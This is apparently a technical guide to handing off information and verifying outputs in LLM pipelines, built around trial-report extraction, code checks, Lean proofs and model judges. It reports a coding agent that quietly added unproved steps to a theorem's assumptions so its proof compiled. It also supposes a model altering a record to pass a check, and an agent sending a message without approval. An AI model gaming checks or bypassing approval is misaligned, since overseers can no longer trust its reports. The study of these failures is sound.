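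The quotation should include any qualifier, because summaries tend to lose qualifiers before facts. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scored how well handoffs preserved phrases that limited the use of a fact, such as "for the coordinator only". On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was about 0.80 in ordinary free text and 0.57 under a 25-word limit, while nearly all the facts survived. A handoff can also keep a qualifier but weaken it. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a reviewer notes that approval is missing, the handoff describes approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the message anyway. For a trial report, the words to copy exactly include "exploratory", "unadjusted" and "among those who completed treatment".

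These items can be false even when they fit a schema. In *Facts Without Rules*, a correct list of who could see each fact prevented all leaks in 48 tests, but a corrupted list in the same format allowed 44 leaks.

A field with no value should be marked either "searched and not found" or "not searched". Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that split the diagnosis of computer faults among several workers. In one set of runs, 98 of 554 workers passed on nothing, and the next stage could not distinguish this from a search that had found nothing.

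The same study shows that ordinary code can lose information before a model reads it. The software cut long results at a fixed number of characters, which always removed whatever came last. Among the results it cut, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%. If a program has to shorten a message, it should drop whole entries and record that it did so.

A message between stages is usually better without the sender's arguments. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) measured how far models' judgements drifted when each model in a chain received the previous model's view. The drift was 0.097 when the message contained a position, a confidence rating and written reasons, and 0.021 without the reasons. If a stage has to judge the evidence for itself, a quotation from the trial report is more useful than an argument for one answer.

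### A lossy message and its repair

Suppose the group wants to avoid sending the full trial report three times. It has the treatment call write notes for the other two calls and asks it to "list the key facts and numbers". For one trial, the call writes:

```
Drug: 40 mg. Comparison: placebo.
Participants: 204, 188, 201.
Main outcome: death.
Hazard ratios: 0.71, 0.82.
Serious adverse events: 31.
```

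Every number occurs in the trial report. But the participants call cannot tell that 204 people were assigned to the drug and 188 analysed, or that the 31 adverse events include people on a lower dose. The result call cannot tell which hazard ratio is for death. The group rewrites the instruction using the fields above, and the new message reads:

```
Treatment      40 mg once daily (the higher of two doses)
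Comparison     placebo

Assigned       40 mg: 204 people; placebo: 201 people
               p. 4: "We assigned 204 people to 40 mg and 201 to placebo"

Main outcome   death within two years
               p. 3: "The primary outcome was death within two years"

Effect         hazard ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.96
               main outcome, 40 mg against placebo
               p. 9: "Death, 40 mg v. placebo: 0.82 (0.70 to 0.96)"

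Serious        NOT FOUND for 40 mg (searched the whole report)
adverse        p. 11 gives only a total for both doses
events
```

The group then uses its 200 labelled reports to test each message with and without re-grounding. The table gives the number of correct records, and these numbers are again invented.

| Calls that see the trial report | Bare list | Repaired message |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 150 | 180 |
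| Treatment and participants | 156 | 183 |
| Treatment and result | 179 | 188 |
| All three | 191 | 191 |

With the bare list, including the trial report in the result call corrects 29 records, and including it in the participants call corrects six. Including it in both corrects 41, because another six records had errors in both parts. The repaired message corrects 30 records without the report in either call, but it still leaves out details that the result call sometimes needs.

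When all three calls see the trial report, the two messages do equally well on this sample. The group keeps the repaired one because a later check can compare its quotations with the source. With that message, the participants call could probably work from the notes alone. That would lose three records out of 200, a difference that could be due to chance, so for now the group still sends the full report to all three calls.

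## Checking outputs with code

The group's three-call pipeline still gets nine of the 200 sample records wrong. The records now include quotations and page numbers, so a program can compare many of the values with the trial report. Code gives the same result every time on the same record and takes almost no computing time, but it tests only the conditions a programmer has written.

### What each check catches

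The table runs roughly from cheap to costly.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and schema | Unreadable output, missing fields, text where a number belongs | Any wrong value of the right type |
| Ranges and units | A negative count, a dose of 40 grams | A wrong value within the normal range |
| Agreement between fields | An estimate outside its interval | Fields that are wrong in the same way |
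| Quotation in the source | An invented or altered passage | A real passage about something else |
| Recomputed arithmetic | A total that differs from the sum of its parts | Correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers |
| Unit tests | Code that fails on a tested input | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Constraint solver | Values that cannot all be true together | Values that are possible but false |
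| Proof checker | A step that does not follow | A theorem that differs from the intended one |

The first five checks each need a few lines of code. Their order matters because a program must parse a record before it can compare two of its fields. If software already enforces the schema during generation, the first check mostly catches records that the output limit cut short.

A unit test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent repairing software whose timestamps lose their time zone. The repair passes its own test but breaks three older tests that relied on the previous format, so all the tests have to run after each change. In the trial-report job, unit tests check the group's own code, such as the function that turns "20 mg twice daily" into 40 mg.

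A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. Suppose a report says that 15.4% of the people on a drug had headaches. That can't be a share of the 204 people assigned to the drug, because 31 people would be 15.2% and 32 would be 15.7%. But 29 of the 188 people analysed is 15.4%, so the percentage probably refers to that group. A short loop can work this out for one percentage, but a solver is worth the effort when many unknown counts depend on one another.

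### Five checks on one record

The group writes five checks for trials that report a hazard ratio:

```
1  SCHEMA      all twelve fields are present, and each has
               the right type or is null
2  RANGE       group sizes are whole numbers above 0;
               the dose has a unit and is below 5,000 mg;
               the effect is between 0.05 and 20
3  AGREEMENT   lower limit <= effect <= upper limit
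4  QUOTATION   each quotation occurs in the report
               and contains the value it supports
5  ARITHMETIC  effect = square root of (lower x upper limit),
               allowing for rounding
```

The fifth check works because researchers usually calculate the interval for a hazard ratio on a logarithmic scale, where the estimate lies halfway between the limits. On the ordinary scale, the estimate is therefore the square root of the product of the limits. For limits of 0.70 and 0.96, that is 0.82, though 0.81 would also be acceptable because the reported limits are rounded.

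Suppose the model takes the effect from one row of a table and the interval from another:

```
Effect     0.71
           p. 9: "Hospital admission, 40 mg v. placebo:
                  0.71 (0.58 to 0.87)"

Interval   0.70 to 0.96
           p. 9: "Death, 40 mg v. placebo:
                  0.82 (0.70 to 0.96)"
```

The record passes the schema and range checks because its values are ordinary numbers, and the agreement check because 0.71 lies just inside the interval. It also passes the fourth check because both quotations occur on page 9 and contain the right digits. It fails the arithmetic check because 0.71 is too far from 0.82.

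If the model had also taken the interval from the hospital row, the record would have passed all five checks, because the square root of 0.58 × 0.87 is 0.71. The group could require the quotation for the effect to contain "death", the main outcome. That rule would catch the error, but it would also reject a correct record from a report whose table says "all-cause mortality".

### Gates before judges

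Some questions are hard to settle with code, such as whether two phrases describe the same outcome. For questions that the gates (code checks) cannot settle, Afoud and Wu add an optional *judge*, a model that receives only outputs that pass the gates. A controlling program enforces the decisions of both the gates and the judge, so the generator cannot bypass a rejection.

They added this design to ReAct, a common type of agent that alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. In their pilot, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered five questions that each required linking four facts scattered among 20 paragraphs.

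| Version | Runs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 |
| Agent with a planning step | 10 | 0 |
| Agent with gates | 10 | 8 |
| Agent with gates and a planning step | 10 | 1 |
| Agent with gates, judges and a planning step | 7 | 4 |

The agents without gates never finished, searching until they reached a limit on steps or tokens. The agent with gates but no planning step answered correctly in all but two runs, when it declined to answer. Gates accounted for eight of the nine corrections in the study and judges for one. A correction is a retry after a rejection that produced a different answer, which the checks then accepted.

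This evidence is weak. The second round of runs with gates repeated the first exactly, so eight out of ten amounts to four out of five questions. The versions with gates also had loop controls, including one that blocked repeated searches, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might have prevented the endless loops. No version gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot could not test whether gates catch them. Such answers appeared in informal runs with larger models, and the judge rejected some that had passed every gate.

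The planning step caused errors that gates on single steps could not catch. In one run, the second step returned a person's name, but the third needed a region. Each result looked valid by itself. A gate that compared each step's output type with the type the next step needed would have caught the mismatch without a model call.

The judge also found a fault that led to a better gate. The agent had submitted a placeholder, three dots in brackets, as its answer, and all seven answer gates had accepted it. Three lines of code were enough to block it. Afoud and Wu suggest running a judge during development and, where possible, writing a gate for each fault it repeatedly finds.

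### Letting a model write the checks

A model can also write the checking code. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) started with outputs labelled right or wrong and had a model write several small sets of Python functions to tell them apart. A search program then improved the sets over 20 rounds. In each round, it picked a promising set and showed a model some wrong outputs the set had accepted and some right ones it had rejected. The model listed the loopholes and the rules that were too strict, and another model call rewrote the functions. The search rewarded accuracy and penalised large sets.

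The final sets had only one to six checking functions. The largest improvement came in a test where a model had to call a series of software functions. GPT-5.4's set rose from 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100 on that test, measured by F1, which is high only if a check accepts most right outputs and few wrong ones. But the starting score was very poor. The scores appear to average the F1 for right outputs and the F1 for wrong ones, in which case a check that rejected everything would have scored 27.7.

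These scores also come from the same outputs that guided the search. For a fairer test, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the finished sets to answers from a different model. On function calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro's set scored 74.3, up from 23.7 for its first version. GPT-5.4's set scored 49.7, no better than its first version, and GPT-5.4 mini's set scored 3.6 points lower than its first version. Giving GPT-4.1 the best sets as tools for checking its own drafts raised its accuracy on four tests by 1.6 to 17.0 points.

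The functions always give the same verdict on the same input, but a model supplies part of that input by extracting the values they need. The best set of functions for competition mathematics compares the final answer with a "reference answer", which a pipeline would not normally have for a new problem. The research group could use the method to get ideas for checks from its labelled records, as long as it read the code and tested it on other reports.

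### Confidence for each field

A strict parser can reject a record whose values are all correct. *PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) measured this with six small open-weight models that extracted six fields, such as the lens and shutter speed, from descriptions of photographs. In 35 to 45% of the format failures, the model had wrapped valid JSON in code fences. Simple rules that removed the fences, repaired punctuation and standardised units raised the best model's F1 for extracted values from 0.685 to 0.745.

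Kotte then trained a small classifier to estimate, from the description and a model's record, the probability that each field was right. The software started with the best model's values. It replaced a value if another model's had a clearly higher probability, and left the field empty if no value was likely enough. F1 rose to 0.890, close to the 0.896 that a perfect choice among the six models' values would have achieved. Without the description as input to the classifier, F1 was 0.695.

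Much of this gain depends on having several models' answers to choose from. The classifier also needed 248,964 training examples, all about photographs, while the group has only 200 labelled reports. Scoring each field separately would still suit the trial records, because a person could check one doubtful dose without rereading all twelve fields.

The group should not copy Kotte's rule of filling missing fields with `null`, because that would hide the difference between a field omitted by mistake and a value that is not in the report.

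### Proof checking in Lean

A formal proof spells out every step of a mathematical argument so that a program can check it against the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular system for formal proofs among mathematicians. A small program called the *kernel* makes the final check. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and assumptions in the file, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

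Translating ordinary proofs into Lean once took years of human work, but AI made it practical in 2026. According to Hales, AI produced Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking a proof that long can require a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician who tried to compile the proof describes running out of memory and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

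The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake, but a mistake that leaves the statement provable is harder to spot.

Ilin documents such a mistake in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026). Over ten days, a coding agent turned a new theorem about charged plasma into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, and the kernel accepted the proof. Ilin meant the theorem to cover smooth functions, which have derivatives of every order. But the symbol in the formal statement meant "analytic", a stricter condition, so the theorem covered fewer cases than intended. Neither Ilin nor the agent noticed, even though the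 agent had repeatedly reviewed the work with instructions to look for reasons to reject it. After Ilin announced the result, Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Lean's mathematics library, checked only one line and found the error there.

The correction was easy, and the new version requires so few derivatives that it covers more cases than Ilin first intended. Ilin also proved in Lean that at least one solution satisfies all twelve of the theorem's assumptions. This rules out the possibility that the theorem is true only because nothing meets its assumptions.

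Mismatches like this are common in AI translations. In *Turing Agent* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues had an agent translate 143 statements from theoretical computer science. Nearly all the translations compiled, but only about 57 to 62% kept the original meaning, depending on the model. Intermediate steps can change too. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that one lemma in OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow needs five extra derivatives, while the paper's version needs four. The kernel checks the Lean argument, not the wording of the paper.

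The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 it accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. An older version of an independent checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug, according to Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians turned to that kernel in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

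Checking a proof with more kernels does not help if the statement itself is wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The false version used such a subtraction to test whether two primes added up to the target, so it accepted 3 + 3 as a solution for 20. Six kernels approved the proof, but trying the statement on the number 20 exposed the error. Working through a few small cases by hand is an easy way to test any formal statement.

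### Gaps, false rejections and fitted outputs

The five checks on trial records test conditions that only partly capture what the group wants. Suppose they reject three of the nine wrong records in the sample and four of the 191 correct ones. Two of the four correct records come from a journal that prints decimals with a raised dot, so the program cannot find "0.82" in the quotation "0·82". The third has the correct daily dose of 40 mg, but its quotation says "20 mg twice daily", so the program cannot find "40" there. The fourth comes from a report in which the researchers used a method that does not place the estimate halfway between the limits on a logarithmic scale.

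After the group updates the program to read raised dots and convert doses, the checks accept 190 of the 191 correct records and six of the nine wrong ones. Of the accepted records, 96.9% are correct, compared with 95.5% without the checks, a verifier gain of only 1.4 percentage points. Earlier repairs had already removed most of the errors that code catches easily.

A generator's output can also pass a check without doing the task. When Ilin's agent could not prove a difficult step, it often added that step to the theorem's assumptions. The code still compiled and the number of marked gaps stayed low, but by the fourth day the theorem had 42 assumptions. Ilin had to tell the agent that a marked gap was better than an unnecessary assumption.

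The reference manual for Lean describes a stronger defence for high-risk cases. A person states the theorem in a separate, trusted file, and a tool called comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. If an agent adds an assumption, its proof fails the check.

The same thing could happen with the record that combined two rows. If the program reports that the effect of 0.71 does not match its interval, the model might replace the interval with the one for hospital admission. The new record would pass every check and still be wrong. To find out how often this happens, the group can compare its own labels with the records that passed only after a retry.

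### Testing the checks with seeded errors

Nine wrong records are too few to measure the checks' false acceptance rate precisely. Six passed, which gives a rate of 67%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 35% to 88%. The group can get more data by seeding errors, which means copying correct records, putting a known mistake in each copy and counting how many the checks reject.

The seeded mistakes must resemble the model's own. If the group changed 204 to 188 but kept the quotation about 204 people, the quotation check would catch every case. A model that confuses the two numbers will usually quote the sentence about the 188 people analysed, so the seeded record should contain that quotation too. The group makes 100 copies for each type of error, with these invented results:

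| Seeded error | Rejected | Check that rejects most |
|---|---|---|
| Text in place of a number | 100 | Schema |
| Two digits of the effect swapped | 100 | Quotation |
| Effect from another row, with its quotation | 86 | Arithmetic |
| Effect and interval from another row, with quotations | 0 | None |
| People analysed instead of assigned, with the quotation | 0 | None |

An average over these rows would be meaningless because it would depend on how many errors of each type the group chose to seed. To estimate a false acceptance rate, the group has to weight each row by how often the model makes that type of error. It also has to run the checks on unaltered records, including some with unusual but valid wording, because a program that rejected everything would score 100 in every row.

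Developers of Lean kernels keep a shared set of test files for a similar purpose. In a January 2026 test, one checker accepted a kind of declaration that the official kernel rejects (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). Breitner judged the case borderline because nobody could use it to prove something false. So when a checker misses a seeded error, someone still has to decide how much harm the error could do.

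For the trial records, confusing people analysed with people assigned matters enough to justify another check. The group also asks the model for the size of every treatment group and the total number of people assigned. In the running example, the treatment groups have 204, 202 and 201 people, which add up to the reported total of 607. If the model returns 188 instead of 204, the sum is 591 and the program rejects the record. When the test is repeated, the new check catches 71 of the 100 seeded confusions. It misses the other 29 because those reports do not state a total.

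## Checking outputs with a language model

The group's five code checks accept 196 of the 200 sample records, and six of those are wrong. Suppose one of the six gives the effect and interval for hospital admission instead of death. A second model call could catch the mismatch by comparing the quotation with the main outcome. But that call can also make mistakes, so its value depends on how often it accepts wrong records and how often it rejects correct ones.

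### What a verdict is worth

A verifier's *precision* is the share of the outputs it accepts that are correct. It depends on the generator's accuracy *p*, the true acceptance rate *t* (for correct outputs) and the false acceptance rate *f* (for wrong ones). Subtracting *p* from the precision gives the verifier gain:

```
precision      =  p × t / (p × t + (1 - p) × f)

verifier gain  =  precision - p

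               =  p × (1 - p) × (t - f) / (p × t + (1 - p) × f)
```

Suppose a generator gets 780 of 1,000 records right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct records and 30% of the wrong ones. The verifier accepts 741 correct records and 66 wrong ones, so its precision is 741 / 807, or 91.8%, which is 13.8 percentage points above the generator's 78% accuracy. If it accepted 60% of the wrong records instead, it would accept 132 of them, and its precision would be 84.9%, a gain of 6.9 points.

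If the two rates are equal, *t* − *f* is zero and so is the gain, because the verifier removes correct and wrong records in the same proportion, however strict it is. If it accepts wrong records at a higher rate than correct ones, the gain is negative.

A verifier's own accuracy can be misleading, because one that accepted all 1,000 records would give the right verdict 78% of the time and have no gain. The gain also ignores correct outputs that the verifier rejects. In the example there are 39 of them, and each needs a retry or a review.

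### Which model should do the checking

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) introduced verifier gain, a formula that predicts the benefit of asking a generator for new answers until a verifier accepts one. The formula assumes unlimited attempts. They tested it on 144 pairs of models with at most ten attempts per problem, and its predictions tracked the real improvement more closely as the number of attempts grew.

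The main study tested 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks: two sets of mathematics problems, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, and four sets of questions on common sense, science and social science. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about the solution, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers compared how models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as a large Llama 3 model checking a small one), and answers from other families.

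On average, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were not better judges of their own work. They accepted wrong answers from themselves and their own family more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

To find out why, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the lists. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers one accepted from the other. When the models came from different families, the gain from verification fell as similarity rose. This is probably because a verifier that tends to make a certain mistake also tends to accept it in another model's solution. The study shows only a correlation, and the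 researchers do not settle what causes the bias.

Models that check their work while solving a problem gain little from checking it again afterwards. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, presumably because they had already fixed the errors they could recognise. Counting phrases is an indirect measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. But a comparison of Qwen models before and after training in reasoning supports the same conclusion. The training made them better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families, but reduced their gain from checking their own.

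The gains also depended on the task, and were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in questions of fact. Checking a finished Sudoku grid takes much less work than filling one in, whereas checking a fact about chemistry takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Checking a trial record is probably closer to the Sudoku case, because the verifier can start from a quoted sentence instead of searching the whole report. However, none of the nine benchmarks involved a source document, and the models are at least a year old.

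### How often model verifiers err

Weak verifiers tend to accept almost everything. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of leading models' solutions to recent competition problems. The researchers tested 29 verifiers on these steps, 780 of which were wrong. GPT-5 did best, averaging 86.5% across two measures, the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. GPT-4.1 averaged 56.2%, barely better than guessing. Its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones.

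Other verifiers are too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the verifiers that developers use to train models. In one study, a language model checking competition mathematics accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In another, a model trained to score mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The table applies each pair of rates to a generator that is right 78% of the time.

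| Verifier | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on proof steps | 98% | 86% | 95% | 80% |
| Language model on mathematics | 83.8% | 33.6% | 73% | 90% |
| Trained scorer on mathematics | 60.8% | 2.0% | 48% | 99% |

The rates come from different tests, so the table illustrates the effect of each kind of error but cannot be used to rank the verifiers. The trained scorer would suit a job where it is easy to make new attempts and important to avoid wrong records, as long as it did not reject the same hard reports on every attempt.

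A verifier's error rates also depend on the material. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Irrelevant text in an answer can also cause model judges to make errors, so it makes sense to show the judge only the record and its quotations, without the generator's commentary.

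A verifier that relies on memory may also approve outdated facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and kept that ability longer when trained on other material, which supports the idea that checking a fact can be easier than recalling it. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked for it and still confirmed the old one if someone proposed it. A judge without the trial report could approve a dose or result that a later publication has corrected. The group therefore gives the judge the report and asks whether the record agrees with it.

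### Designing the check

A judge can assess an answer as a whole or one step at a time. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared the two methods on 21 proofs that experts had already judged. A model that assessed each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed presented false claims from unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous style. Sun's step-by-step agent caught all ten but failed to approve three of the 11 valid proofs. One of those three relied on a convention among specialists that a certain kind of group is linear. The agent did not recognize the convention and did not accept the assumption.

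Sun's agent tries to write out each step in full, noting which claims come from the proof and which from outside. It can call a step flawed only if it identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must re-examine that finding before rejecting the proof. The comparison used too few proofs to estimate error rates precisely.

The best way to ask a model to check steps depends on the model. Pandit and colleagues compared asking directly for the first wrong step with asking for a verdict on every step. Asking for a verdict on every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error from 52 to 63 out of 100, but lowered the score of Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller open-weight model, from 45 to 34. In the trial records, each field is a natural step to check, and the group can test both methods on its own sample.

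A detailed explanation from a model acting as judge does not prove that it checked anything. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which Qwen3-8B gave the wrong verdict. In one, it approved a faulty simplification by repeating it instead of recalculating. In another, it rejected the correct area of a rectangle because the diagram left it unclear which side was the length. The researchers could make the model stricter or more lenient by changing its internal state just before it assessed a step, which suggests that it leans towards a verdict before it writes its reasons. When made uniformly stricter, it caught more errors but also rejected more correct work. A prompt can at least require evidence that takes some checking to produce, such as the row and column heading that locate an estimated effect in a table.

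Written criteria define which faults matter. Without them, the judge may reject a record that has "heart failure" where the report has "chronic heart failure", or accept one with a more serious difference. The group's criteria might class omitting "chronic" as minor, and giving an effect for the wrong outcome, dose or time of measurement as substantial. Sun's agent failed to approve three valid proofs, which suggests that criteria should also state the conventions of the field.

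The judge should start in a fresh context, without the conversation or reasoning that produced the record. If it first reads a persuasive argument from the generator that 188 is the number assigned, it may be less likely to look for 204. This advice is based mostly on practical experience, because these studies do not test it in isolation. A fresh context also does not remove errors that two calls to the same model share, so using a judge from another model family is a separate precaution.

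Having the judge report faults without changing the record is safer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models judge their own answers and redo those they considered wrong. When the models gave one verdict per answer, they flagged 68% of the wrong answers but also 33% of the right ones. Correction made 10.9% of the originally right answers wrong and fixed 6.2% of the originally wrong ones.

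Because the two percentages refer to different groups, the net effect depends on the starting accuracy. At these rates, correction lowers accuracy when more than about 36% of the first answers are right. A generator that was right 78% of the time would lose 8.5 percentage points and regain only 1.4. When the verdicts came from an answer key, the method scored 20 to 40% above ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the models' own verdicts were the main obstacle.

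Asking a verifier for several judgements helps less than it would if the verdicts were independent, because repeated calls tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct records and 30% of wrong ones, and a record passes only if three verdicts are all favourable. With independent verdicts, 86% of the correct records would pass and only 2.7% of the wrong ones. When Samanta and colleagues took nine verdicts per answer, correction spoiled at least as large a share of the right answers as it repaired of the wrong ones, under either a majority or a unanimous vote. Requiring all nine verdicts to be "wrong" cut the share of right answers spoiled to 6.0%, but the share of wrong answers repaired fell to 3.5%.

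Using different models does not make the verdicts fully independent either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. More reasoning per verdict can be a better use of tokens than more verdicts. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B improved its score from 60 to 71, while a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort verdicts barely changed the score.

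### The referee in Rethlas

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, a system for research mathematics that uses two agents. The first searches the literature, tries examples and writes a proof. The second checks the proof in order for skipped steps, errors and unused assumptions, since an unused assumption may mean that part of the argument is missing. It also looks up each cited theorem to confirm that it exists, that it applies, and that its terms mean the same thing in the source as in the proof. It sends its findings back to the first agent.

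In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026), who helped to build Rethlas, compares its second agent to a journal referee. The generator keeps its context between attempts, so it has a record of which approaches failed. The referee starts with a fresh context each time and receives only the proof and its references. It returns a summary, a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair. It accepts a proof only if it finds no critical errors or gaps.

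Ju and colleagues used this system to settle a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. A second system then translated the proof into Lean, which confirmed the result, but the second system had to fill non-trivial gaps in the proof that the referee had accepted. A proof may therefore still have gaps when the referee's list is empty.

Rethlas also proved a result about algebraic groups in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof for the same problem. This comparison does not show how much the referee contributed, because Rethlas also has its own search engine and research instructions. Rethlas's proof contained one faulty citation. To make citations easier to check, Rethlas requires the generator to quote every outside theorem in full. The theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book, so the generator cited a survey instead, but the survey's version lacked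 the part that the proof relied on.

A referee's false acceptances matter more when later work builds on what it accepts. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, runs several generators at once and stores each accepted lemma for the others to use. In one project it stored 3,157 lemmas and similar facts, and the final theorem depended on 499 of them. If 1% of accepted facts were wrong, independently of one another, the chance that all 499 were right would be below 1%. Liu reports occasional false acceptances in Danus and cites them as a reason to build a stricter verifier.

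### Proposing and validating errors in OSVerify

That verifier, OSVerify, splits the search for errors between two roles. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. A *proposer* looks for as many possible errors as it can, and a *validator* then judges each one separately.

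```
split the solution in two, and split each half again
for the whole solution and for each part:
    PROPOSER lists possible errors in it
for each different error:
    VALIDATOR judges it 16 times:
        not real, minor or substantial
    score = share of "substantial" verdicts
reject the solution if the highest score reaches the threshold
```

Both roles see the full problem and solution, so the proposer does not mistake a definition from an earlier part for a missing one. Taking the highest score makes sense because one serious error invalidates a proof. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so Nie and colleagues set the threshold by first deciding what share of them they are willing to reject, then rejecting as many wrong solutions as that limit allows.

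They tested the method with weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's own ability. For the baseline, they asked the same model for 16 verdicts on the whole solution and used the share of rejections as the score. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b accepted when it could reject at most 5% of the correct ones.

| Test | 16 votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
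|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| Research proofs | 64% | 42% | 38% |

The trained validator learned from labelled examples of substantial and insubstantial errors. Without that training, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong solutions left for a person to review by 46% on average. Increasing the number of votes on whole solutions, up to 64, brought little further improvement.

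These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each test after seeing which of its solutions were correct. Hard2Verify contains only 37 correct solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows just one. With no false rejections allowed, the untrained version could not reject any wrong Putnam solutions. OSVerify also uses many tokens, roughly 187,000 per solution on Hard2Verify, but it did better than voting when both used the same amount. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, the best settings rejected 86% of wrong solutions, compared with 41% for voting.

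With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviews missed. It reported a real mistake in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, although their main conclusions still held after correction. Liu describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong, but OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places in the draft. OSVerify has also checked proofs in Rethlas, and experts confirmed the resulting proofs of three open statements in relative Langlands duality. These results come from OSVerify's own developers, who do not report how many false alarms it raised.

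The same division of work suits the trial records. For the record with the wrong outcome, the two roles might produce:

```
Proposed error                          Validator's finding

The dose should be 20 mg, not 40 mg     Not real: the report gives

"20 mg twice daily"

The condition omits "chronic"           Minor

The effect is for hospital admission,   Substantial: the main outcome
not for the main outcome                is death within two years
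```

A judge that only listed faults might have rejected the record because of the dose, even though the dose is correct. The validator dismisses that objection and confirms the important one.

### Calibrating a verifier

Before relying on a judge, a developer can measure its error rates on outputs that people have labelled. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) did this for a verifier of proofs in theoretical computer science. Experts labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs, and software then revised the prompt until the verifier's verdicts matched more than 90% of the labels. The prompt tells the verifier to tolerate trivial omissions but reject serious gaps, and to check the logic, variables, meaning and exact quantities. The verifier, Gemini 3.1 Flash, judges each proof four times, with a correct proof for comparison, and the proof passes if at least three verdicts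 are favourable.

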